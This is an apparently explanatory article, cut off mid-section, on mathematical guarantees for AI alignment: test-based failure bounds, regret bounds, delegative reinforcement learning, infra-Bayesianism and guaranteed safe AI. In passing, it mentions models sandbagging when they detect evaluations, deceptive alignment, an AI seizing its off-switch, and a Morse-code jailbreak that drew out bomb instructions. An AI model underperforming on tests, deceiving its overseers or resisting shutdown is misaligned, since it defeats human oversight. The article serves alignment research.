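# Four kinds of mathematical guarantee in AI alignment: regret bounds, verified world models, compact proofs and heuristic explanations

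## What a guarantee about an AI system states

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Most of its evidence comes from trials, in which researchers run a system on many inputs, look at the outputs and try to fix what went wrong. The leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. An automatic training process sets those weights, so no engineer wrote the rules the network uses to turn inputs into outputs, and nobody can simply read those rules off the weights. Some researchers therefore want a guarantee, which would be firmer than trials. A guarantee is a mathematical statement about an AI system, together with its assumptions and supporting evidence.

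Four research programs pursue statements of this sort, and they are after rather different things.

A regret bound is a theorem about an agent, a system that acts towards a goal, in an environment it does not yet know. The theorem sets an upper limit on the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for that environment.

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that establishes, with checkable evidence, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This is meant to produce a certificate about what the system does to the world.

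A compact proof establishes a fact about a trained network, such as a lower bound on its accuracy. The proof has to be much shorter than a check of every input, and researchers generally need to understand something about how the network works to find one.

Heuristic explanations also concern a trained network, but they estimate its behaviour without proving anything. They assume no structure in the network beyond what someone has pointed out, so discovering more structure can overturn the estimate.

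### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs a system on n inputs and it fails on none of them. If each input independently triggers a failure with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. At any higher failure rate, the developer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

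A run of 300 tests with no failures puts the failure rate below about 1%, and a run of 3,000 puts it below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a service that answers ten million requests a day could still fail ten thousand times a day.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide, warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless, and advises reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. Very low failure rates require a huge number of tests. Supporting a rate of one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, or about 95 years at one test per second. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded that statistical testing alone would take an impractical amount of testing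 for ordinary software on which lives depend.

How much a clean test record should change anyone's opinion of a model depends on how common the harm would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the model's rate of harmful output is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. Even 100,000 prompts without a harmful output cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate unless the higher rate is above roughly 1.4 in 100,000. Tests of ordinary size therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common harms but almost none about the rarest.

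Better-designed tests help more than longer ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure elicits harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe model 10% of the time. One attempt that elicits no harmful output provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary prompts, when those prompts are used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But the tester must know how often the procedure would work on both kinds of model, and for a failure nobody has seen yet, there is usually no dangerous model to try it on.

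This arithmetic also holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use, and often they don't. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that AI scientists drew up around an international conference, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. Ten thousand tests in plain English without a failure would have given an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, but that bound would have applied only to requests in plain English.

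### Five questions to put to a guarantee

Since guarantees differ so much, it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. What object does it concern? It could be a learning algorithm, a single action that an agent is about to take, or a fixed network whose weights no longer change. A theorem about a learning algorithm does not automatically carry over to a particular network, because the training that produced the network may not have met the theorem's conditions.
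2. What does it range over? It might cover every possible input, every environment in some class, or only a typical draw from a stated distribution.
3. What does it assume? Formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a precise specification, offers in the words of the *Singapore Consensus* "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". Whatever doubt is left sits in the assumptions.
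4. What does it conclude? A bound can be true and useless, such as a proof that a network is right at least 5% of the time. It can also be tight and beside the point, if it concerns accuracy and the worry is about harm.
5. What evidence can somebody else check? A computer can check a formal proof line by line. An outsider can repeat a series of tests, given access to the system. A developer's assurance that its staff looked hard leaves nothing to check.

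The guarantee from the 300 clean tests applies to one fixed system, and the developer has to start the tests again after retraining it or giving it a new tool. It covers inputs like those tested. The calculation assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution the system will meet in use, and that whoever scores the outputs recognises any failure. The conclusion, at 95% confidence, is that the failure rate is at most about 1%, but this doesn't limit how bad a failure could be. The evidence is a log of the tests.

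By this standard, the 3/n bound is a guarantee, though a modest one. The claim that a system passed its tests is not a guarantee on its own, because it includes no assumptions and no conclusion about inputs outside the tests.

### Kinds of mathematical statement

The conclusion of a guarantee can hold in several senses, and much of the disagreement between the four programs is about which sense is worth having. These senses are easier to tell apart in a toy case, a small network trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The network has 10,000 possible inputs.

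A worst-case statement applies to every case that the assumptions allow. In this example, it would be that the network adds all 10,000 pairs correctly, and one wrong answer would make it false. It does not apply to 100 + 5, which is outside the assumptions.

An average-case statement describes average performance over a stated probability distribution of cases. If every pair is equally likely, the network might be right 99.9% of the time and still get ten pairs wrong. The statement would remain true even for someone who needed only those ten sums and got a wrong answer every time.

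A probabilistic statement comes with a stated chance of being wrong. Under the 3/n bound, for example, if 300 randomly drawn pairs contain no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation and notes that, unlike the absolute proofs of formal methods, they always leave some chance that the true failure rate exceeds the certified one. Its bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, and is very cautious. For 300 tests without a failure, it gives a ceiling of about 7% rather than 1%, so a developer relying on it could abandon a model that was safe enough.

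An asymptotic statement describes what happens in the limit as some quantity grows without bound. An example is "the network's error rate tends to zero as the number of training examples grows." This can be true even if the network still gets half its sums wrong after a billion examples.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) contains both a probabilistic and an asymptotic statement, and the difference between them matters in practice. In the paper's setting, a developer tests a system on one task after another and records each new type of failure. The quantity of interest is the chance that the next output contains a type of failure not yet recorded. The asymptotic result is that this chance never rises and tends to zero as testing continues, provided that the possible outputs form a countable set (one that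 could be written out as a list, possibly endless). This is reassuring, but it does not give the number of tests needed to make the chance small. For any number of tests fixed in advance, there could be so many different rare failures that the next output would still almost certainly contain a new one.

Their probabilistic result does give the developer a rule for when to stop testing. The method computes a running upper bound on the chance of a new type of failure. The developer may check the bound after every test and stop once it drops below a chosen threshold, say 1%. The true chance is then also below the threshold, with a chosen confidence, say 95%. This guarantee depends on assumptions much like those behind the 3/n bound. In the basic version, the tasks are independent draws from the distribution of real use, and somebody can tell for certain whether an output contains a failure and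 whether its type is new. Li and colleagues extend the method to handle known differences between test tasks and real ones, and to let a cheap but fallible automatic judge do part of the labelling.

A defeasible statement can be revised when someone points out further structure or evidence. Suppose the adding network gets the last digit right on 70% of pairs and the rest of the sum right on 70% of pairs. If nobody knows of a link between the two kinds of error, a natural estimate is that it gets the whole sum right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. If someone then notices that both errors always occur on the same pairs, the estimate rises to 70%, though 49% was reasonable at the time. A proof from the same two figures could establish only that the network is right on at least 40% of pairs, because each kind of error affects 30% of pairs and the two together affect at most 60%.

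A guarantee can combine these senses. For example, a bound for a learning agent may hold for every environment in a class, which is a worst-case claim, and within each environment it may apply to the average over chance events.

### The failures in question

The value of a guarantee depends on which failures it would rule out, and six failures matter most here. A misspecified objective is a goal that the designers wrote down but that differs from what they wanted, so a system can meet the stated goal and still perform badly. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a chatbot that learns to pander to each user's opinions because its training rewarded answers that users approve of. A wrongly generalized goal is one that a network learns because it agrees with the intended objective on the training inputs, although the two differ on other inputs. Deceptive alignment occurs when a trained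 system behaves well during training or testing in pursuit of a goal other than the intended one.

Even a handful of rare catastrophic outputs would do too much harm, and sampling is unlikely to find them because they are so infrequent. An agent that learns by trial and error makes an irreversible mistake when it enters a trap, a state from which no later behaviour can recover the lost value. A world model is wrong when it omits or misstates something that matters about the system's surroundings, and then even a flawless proof may fail to describe what the system will do.

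Deceptive alignment is especially hard to test for. If a system behaves differently when it detects a test, the results don't show how it will behave in real use, no matter how many inputs are tested. Kaur notes that models can already deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation.

### What researchers and developers ask for

The *Singapore Consensus*, which came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, separates verification, which checks whether the builders built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. Verification, however rigorous, does not fix a misspecified objective, because that is a failure of validation. The document expresses hope for numerical limits on risk like those industry already has for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but it acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong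 assurances about frontier systems, the most capable ones of the day, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour.

Meanwhile, much of the discussion has turned to safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) states the underlying demand that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case can draw on test results, expert judgement and facts about how a company operates. It could also include a mathematical guarantee as evidence, and the rest of the argument would then have to defend the guarantee's assumptions.

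In September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI took up the idea for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

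The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the accompanying guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The measures it lists include penalties for models that exploit their test environments, stronger sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), tamper-proof logs, live monitoring, and a check on whether models recognise that they are being tested. None of these is a mathematical guarantee about the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases as a process, and that it still relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

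## Regret bounds for learning agents

Vanessa Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and started the learning-theoretic agenda, an alignment program built largely around regret bounds. The program aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, according to Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Researchers in the program state a property they want an agent to have and then look for algorithms that provably have it. If they can show that no algorithm does, they change the property or add an assumption.

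Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure does not protect a user whose password is their birthday. Someone still has to check that the theorem's assumptions hold in the real system. On this view, experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results carry over to larger systems or different algorithms.

### What a regret bound promises

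The agent acts in rounds. In each round it chooses an action, observes something and receives a reward. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. Let V*(E, T) be the expected total reward over T rounds of the best policy for environment E, and let V(π, E, T) be the expected total for the agent's own policy π. The agent's regret is

R(π, E, T) = V*(E, T) − V(π, E, T).

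The best policy for E is chosen with full knowledge of E, which the agent lacks at the start. Regret therefore measures how much worse the agent does because of this missing knowledge, and it can never be negative.

Since the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, a theorem has to cover a class of them. Worst-case regret is the largest R(π, E, T) over all E in the class. Bayesian regret is the average, weighted by a prior, which is a probability assigned to each environment in advance. If there are N equally likely environments, the worst-case regret is at most N times the Bayesian regret, because no term in the average is negative. With a thousand such environments, a Bayesian regret of 10 could mean a regret of 10,000 in one and zero in the rest.

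Regret is sublinear if R/T, the agent's average loss per round, tends to zero as T grows. This is the usual mathematical meaning of "the agent learns its environment". If regret grows like √T, for example, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per round. But the bound limits only the total loss. If a single round can be that bad, a bound of 1,000 over a million rounds allows a loss of 500 in one round, as long as the losses in all the others add up to no more than 500.

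The standard example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of K slot machines ("arms"), each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards between −1 and 1. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the usual algorithm, called Upper Confidence Bound. For each arm, the algorithm takes the average reward so far and adds a bonus of 2√(ln T / t), where t is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest sum. The bonus makes the agent optimistic about arms it has rarely tried. Pulling such an arm either earns a high reward or shrinks the bonus enough that the agent soon moves on.

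The regret of this algorithm is at most 8√(KT ln T) + 3K in every such bandit. For ten arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 94,000, or 0.09 per round. For ten arms and a hundred million rounds, it is about 1.1 million, or 0.011 per round. Every policy has a regret of at least √(KT)/10 in some bandit, so no algorithm can guarantee less than that. For ten arms and a million rounds, this lower bound is about 316.

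### Traps

A bad pull of a slot machine costs one round. Things are very different when an action has permanent effects.

Suppose an agent faces two buttons, and its first press fixes its reward forever. In environment 1, pressing A brings a reward of 1 in every round and pressing B brings 0. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. Let p be the probability that the agent presses A first. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the environments, so p must be the same in both. The best policy earns T over T rounds in either environment. The agent's expected regret is therefore (1 − p)T in environment 1 and pT in environment 2. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more.

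Every policy thus loses at least half the attainable value in one of the two environments, and later learning can't recover the loss. Under a prior that makes the environments equally likely, the average regret is exactly T/2 for every p, so even a perfect Bayesian reasoner has linear regret.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains how most regret bounds for reinforcement learning get around the problem of traps. Some assume that the environment has none. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the environment after each episode or define regret so that any trap the agent has already entered is taken as given. Many algorithms with such bounds keep trying random actions, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulation, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot if no simulation is accurate enough to train it in.

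Traps also make planning hard. Kosoy notes that when traps are possible, even approximating the best policy for a given prior is NP-hard, meaning researchers know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists. The problem is NP-hard even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

Even without traps, some environments can't be learned at a reasonable speed. In another of Kosoy's examples, a terminal gives a reward only after the agent types an n-bit password. A wrong guess does no lasting harm, since the agent can start again. Describing this environment takes little more than n bits, but the agent needs on the order of 2ⁿ guesses. A 40-bit password has about 1.1 trillion possible values. So no theorem can guarantee fast learning in every environment that has a short description, even if all mistakes are reversible.

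### Asking an advisor

The two-button argument shows that the agent needs information from a source other than its own trial and error. For any task people can already do, somebody has this information, though they may not be able to write it down. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or let an advisor act in its place for that round. When it delegates, it observes the advisor's action and the result. With two buttons, delegating once solves the problem.

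The theorem covers Markov decision processes, environments in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and one of them must be true. Each round of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so the agent effectively looks h = 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. For γ = 0.9999, h is 10,000.

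The advisor must be "ε-sane", Kosoy's term for an advisor that never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that, in every state, takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. Such an advisor must be very cautious but needs little skill. In a ten-armed bandit where no arm destroys long-run value, someone who pulls arms at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this person would never learn to do well, so the theorem requires the agent to become better than its advisor.

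The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each block of rounds, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that it has not yet discarded. If the advisor might take this action according to all of them, the action is safe according to all of them, because the advisor never enters a trap. The agent goes ahead.
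3. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the action, the agent delegates.
4. The agent updates its beliefs after every round and discards hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than h^(3/4), while the number of delegations grows like h^(1/4). As h increases from 10,000 to 100 million, h^(3/4) as a share of h falls from 10% to 1%, and h^(1/4) rises only from 10 to 100. So as h grows, the share of attainable value the agent loses and the share of rounds in which it needs help both approach zero, even though the environment contains traps.

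Those figures leave out constant factors, which are enormous. The full bound on the share of value lost is

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + K) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where K is the number of actions, t measures how costly recoverable mistakes are, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Take 100 hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1, t = 9 and, generously, C = 1. The bound then stays above 1% until the effective horizon reaches about 10²³ rounds. The theorem establishes that safe learning among traps is possible with occasional help, which is a real result given the impossibility without help. It doesn't provide a number that an engineer could use.

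The condition on the advisor is also stricter than it looks. A surgeon who makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 operations could not serve as the advisor, because the agent would treat the fatal action as safe.

How often an agent has to ask for help depends on how much it can learn about other situations from one answer. Benjamin Plaut and co-authors study this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm.

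In the bad case, every round presents a control panel with two buttons, one of which is fatal, and no panel resembles any other. Each guess halves the agent's chance of survival, which falls below 0.1% after ten guesses. To avoid this risk, the agent has to ask for help every round, so it never becomes self-sufficient.

In the good case, the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 in each round. The mentor presses the left button if the number is below some cutoff and the right button if it is above. The agent knows that there is a cutoff but not where it is. If the new number is lower than one for which the mentor pressed left, or higher than one for which the mentor pressed right, the agent knows which button to press. Otherwise it asks the mentor, so it never makes a mistake. It asks in round n only if the new number is closer to the cutoff than all earlier numbers on the same side,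 which has a probability of at most 2/n. Adding up these probabilities over a million rounds gives an average of fewer than 30 questions.

Plaut and co-authors prove that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also prove that an algorithm exists whose regret and rate of asking both tend to zero if the agent can transfer knowledge between similar inputs and the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Whether this is encouraging depends on how much the dangerous situations in real use resemble each other, which can't be determined from the theorem.

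### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Delegative reinforcement learning assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's N hypotheses. This assumption is implausible for an agent in the real world. The world is far more complex than the agent, so any hypothesis the agent can compute with leaves things out. The world also contains other agents, and if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes.

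A false assumption of realizability can do serious damage. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Each round, it can accept a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the evidence favours the 90% hypothesis over the 10% hypothesis by a factor of 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, so the agent expects to gain 0.7 per bet. It actually loses 0.2 per bet on average. Over a million rounds it loses about 200,000, while growing more certain of the 90% hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of confident error as a main reason to seek alternatives to ordinary Bayesian learning.

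Infra-Bayesianism is the alternative that Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed. A hypothesis M no longer predicts a single probability distribution. For each action a, it gives a set M(a) of distributions over what the agent might observe, and it leaves open which of them will apply. (A designer of guaranteed safe AI can use such sets inside a world model too.) The agent evaluates each action by the worst distribution in the set:

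f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)],

where r(a, o) is the reward for action a and observation o. It then chooses the action with the highest f(a). This is the maximin rule, because the agent maximizes a minimum.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret to match. An environment is consistent with M if, in every round and after any history, the distribution of observations belongs to M(a). The regret of a policy π against M is

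R(π, M, T) = max over environments consistent with M of ( T · max_a f(a) − E[total reward of π] ).

The environment may switch between distributions from round to round, even in response to the agent's earlier actions, as long as it uses only distributions in the sets. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe objects quite well, but only a set of distributions can describe people's behaviour, and people may react to how the robot has treated them.

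In the coin example, suppose one hypothesis is that the chance of heads is between 50% and 95%, and another is that it is between 5% and 50%. The worst case for the bet is now a loss of 0.5 under the first and 1.85 under the second. Refusing the bet brings exactly 0 under both, so the agent refuses. This realizability assumption is weaker, but at least one hypothesis must still contain the true chance of heads. The agent would be unprotected if that chance were below 5%.

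Planning for the worst case need not make an agent too timid to be useful, because the agent can hold several true hypotheses at once, some narrower than others. Suppose this coin lands heads 90% of the time, so that refusing to bet forgoes an average of 0.7 per round. Suppose also that the agent sees the tosses even when it refuses, and that one of its hypotheses puts the chance of heads between 85% and 95%. Under that hypothesis, betting gains at least 0.55 per round on average. Appel and Kosoy point out that a policy with low regret against every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees, which here is 0.55 per round. The agent's caution therefore depends on how narrow its hypotheses are, and an agent with only vague ones would be timid.

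Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of traps. The explainer *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes traps as a separate problem that the theory isn't meant to address. An agent that faces the two buttons without an advisor still has linear regret.

### Regret bounds proved since 2024

In Kosoy's thesis on imprecise bandits, each arm has a fixed but unknown set of distributions instead of a single distribution. The thesis adapts the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm to this setting and proves an upper bound on regret for certain hypothesis classes with a linear structure, as well as lower bounds for particular cases.

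Appel and Kosoy's theory is much more general. In each round, a good algorithm should either earn a high reward or learn something that helps it tell its hypotheses apart. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how hard a class of hypotheses makes it to do either. It is based on how much regret the agent might incur under hypotheses that its chosen actions can't distinguish from its current beliefs. The coefficient was already defined for ordinary hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy extend it to sets of distributions. There is a gap between their upper and lower bounds, but the bounds are close enough to determine which classes allow regret to grow as a power of T with an exponent below 1.

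Two applications improve on earlier results. For robust linear bandits, the bound still grows like √T, but it is now proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of the square of the dimension. The second is reinforcement learning in T episodes of H steps, with S states and K actions, where an adversary picks the transition probabilities from unknown sets. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is H√(S³KT) and the old one was H²(SKT²)^(1/3). For ten states, ten actions, ten steps and a million episodes, the new bound is about a fifth of the old one.

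Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm could match its regret in the episodic setting. The bound describes how much experience an ideal learner would need, without guaranteeing that any computer could do the learning.

In 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent stores the corner points of each set of distributions, which are enough to compute the worst case. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent records the reward it would have expected in them, so that its plans before and after the observation agree. In an environment where no prior was justified, it had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning agents.

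It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds to an agent's actions, not its policy. This assumption fails whenever other people or programs anticipate what the agent will do. The implementation handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes, though. In a stateless problem, no action affects later rounds, so there are no traps.

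### From theorems to an aligned agent

A regret bound guarantees that an agent will score well on a given measure of reward. Drawing a conclusion about alignment requires the further assumption that scoring well on this measure means behaving as people want. Steven Byrnes describes the resulting argument, which doesn't require looking inside the algorithm, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. If an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score poorly on its objective, and a regret bound proves that the AI will score well, then the AI won't seize the switch.

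Byrnes, who prefers to start from the algorithms and address such problems directly, is sceptical of this indirect argument. The argument is weakest in its premise about the objective. If the designers' objective rewards seizing the switch, a better regret bound makes matters worse. Even with a good objective, the bound rules out the seizure only if it would add more regret than the bound allows.

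Kosoy's proposal for the objective is called Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would consider many hypotheses about the universe. For each of them it would

1. identify all the agents that the universe contains,
2. pick out the one that is the user,
3. infer the user's utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility for the user across all the hypotheses.

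Inferring a user's utility function from behaviour is difficult because any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy proposes looking for a utility function that explains the user's behaviour well and is simple to describe, which excludes functions that merely list the behaviour. The AI could identify the user by cause and effect. For example, if it starts up in a room with one person, who reads its outputs while it watches them through a camera, the AI and that person influence each other more directly than the AI and any other agent do. The AI would infer the user's values only from the time before it began to influence them, so that it has no incentive to change the user.

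Kosoy would call an AI aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The definition includes the user's beliefs because a learner with the wrong starting beliefs might settle on a hypothesis that the user would never have accepted, and act disastrously on it. The argument that Physicalist Superimitation avoids this depends on an informal conjecture that two agents of the right type will reach similar conclusions if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

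In 2023 Kosoy described the proposal as informal and said that most of the work on the whole agenda remained to be done. The plan was to finish the general theory of agents, then study toy models, then move towards realistic assumptions and a working system. One known flaw was that the mathematical framework could not represent a user who wants certain computations not to happen, though Kosoy later reported a possible fix. The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 and the implementation of 2026 all belong to the general theory, and none proves that an agent of this type would be aligned. The program is also small. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher at CORAL, but the funding page shows that the request raised nothing.

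### Disasters within a small total

Since a regret bound limits only total loss, an agent can satisfy it and still make a few terrible mistakes. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a catastrophe loses the full 1 in the round where it happens, a regret bound of 1,000 over a million rounds allows a thousand catastrophes. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because regret bounds scale with the range of rewards. Multiplying the penalty by a million also multiplies the bound by a million, so it still allows a thousand catastrophes.

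A defender of regret bounds can reply that a real catastrophe is a trap: an agent that enters it loses all the reward that would have come afterwards. A small enough expected regret does make entering a trap unlikely. If a trap forfeits half of all attainable value, and the agent's expected regret is 1% of all attainable value, then the probability of entering the trap is at most 2%. Delegative reinforcement learning provides such a bound, at least for very long horizons.

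This reply works for catastrophes that happen early and stop the flow of reward. An agent that enters a trap near the end of its horizon loses little reward, so the bound hardly restricts such behavior. Other harms don't stop the reward at all. For example, if reward is measured by finished products, a factory robot that kills a worker and then goes back to work loses almost none.

Plaut and co-authors respond by changing what the agent maximizes. In their setting, each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. If the payoff is 0 in one round and 1 in the other 999,999, the average is 0.999999 but the product is 0. An agent with a nearly optimal product therefore can't make up for a disaster by doing well in other rounds. This seems the better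 answer to the objection, though someone still has to define catastrophe, and the mentor has to be good at avoiding it.

### Proved algorithms and the ones in use

A more practical objection is that nobody has proved bounds this strong for the algorithms behind today's leading AI systems. Kosoy largely agrees. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) lists three desirable properties of an algorithm that predicts the next symbol in a sequence: it runs efficiently, has a strong proven limit on its mistakes, and works on a wide variety of data. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that eventually predicts as well as any computable predictor, has the last two properties, but no computer can run it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, runs efficiently and predicts text extremely well, but it lacks strong, rigorous bounds on its mistakes.

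Some of the agenda's recent work is aimed at building algorithms with all three. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that may give several answers at once. It shows that the best possible number of mistakes over T rounds is always roughly constant, roughly √T or roughly T, depending on the class of hypotheses. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) introduces efficient predictors for highly repetitive sequences and gives limits on their mistakes that depend on how simple the sequence is.

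The second paper in that series adds a predictor for sequences in which a small machine can compute each symbol by reading the digits of its position from right to left. In one such sequence, 0110100110010110…, each symbol shows whether its position, written in binary, contains an odd number of ones. A two-state machine can compute it. For a machine with m states and positions written in base k, the predictor makes at most a constant times km · log(km) · log n mistakes in the first n symbols. For this sequence and a million symbols, the bound is about 160 times the constant, whereas random guessing would make about half a million mistakes.

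This is a strong guarantee for a narrow class of data. These sequences are deterministic and the predictor takes no actions, so traps don't arise, and nothing so far suggests that ordinary language has a low enough complexity by these measures. Efficiency is also harder to guarantee for wider classes. The second paper gives an efficient algorithm that makes few mistakes for a richer measure of complexity, but it gives no useful limit on how much memory the algorithm needs. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) explores the tradeoff between efficiency and expressivity.

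Another reply is that deep learning may already satisfy regret bounds that nobody has worked out. A commenter on Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior, and that deep reinforcement learning does too, although we can't yet describe the right prior or the rate. In a 2023 overview, Kosoy is open to a similar idea but gives the theory of deep learning low priority, because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough might make AI systems more capable before they are safe.

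The commenter may be right, but a guarantee must also specify the prior and the rate at which regret vanishes. The prior determines which environments the bound covers, and without a rate, regret might take a thousand rounds to become small, or 10²³. The claim also concerns average regret over the prior, so it would allow a large loss in any environment with low prior probability.

Kosoy's plan for a real system allows a range of approaches, from formally verifying the production code of an algorithm with proven guarantees to building something only loosely based on the theory and arguing convincingly that the differences don't matter. For a neural network trained by today's methods, any assurance would depend almost entirely on that argument, which would need facts about the particular network that a theorem about some other learning algorithm can't supply.

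## World models, safety specifications and verifiers

Guaranteed safe AI relies on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It does not require a theorem about the learning algorithm or an understanding of the network it produces. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and grouped several older research plans under that name. The paper has 17 authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

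In a toy example, a robot carrying packages through a warehouse has to cross an aisle where people walk. Crossing takes three seconds. In the world model, a worker can move in any direction at up to two metres per second. The safety specification requires that the robot and a worker are never in the crossing at the same time. The verifier proves that the robot meets this specification if it enters only when every worker is more than six metres from the crossing, since a worker covers at most six metres in three seconds.

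Real sensors fail, so suppose the world model also allows the robot to overlook a nearby worker in at most one crossing out of 100,000. The proof then shows that the probability of a violation is at most 0.00001 per crossing. At 1,000 crossings a day, the probability of any violation is at most 1% a day, and the specification has to state whether this is acceptable.

A neural network may steer the robot, and it can be opaque because the proof doesn't refer to it. The proof requires only that something, perhaps a few lines of ordinary code, keeps the robot out of the crossing while the sensors show a worker within six metres.

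The weak point is the two-metre limit. A worker riding an electric scooter at five metres per second covers 15 metres in three seconds. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover a warehouse where workers ride scooters that fast.

### What counts as guaranteed safe

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the three parts together have to produce a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three conditions:

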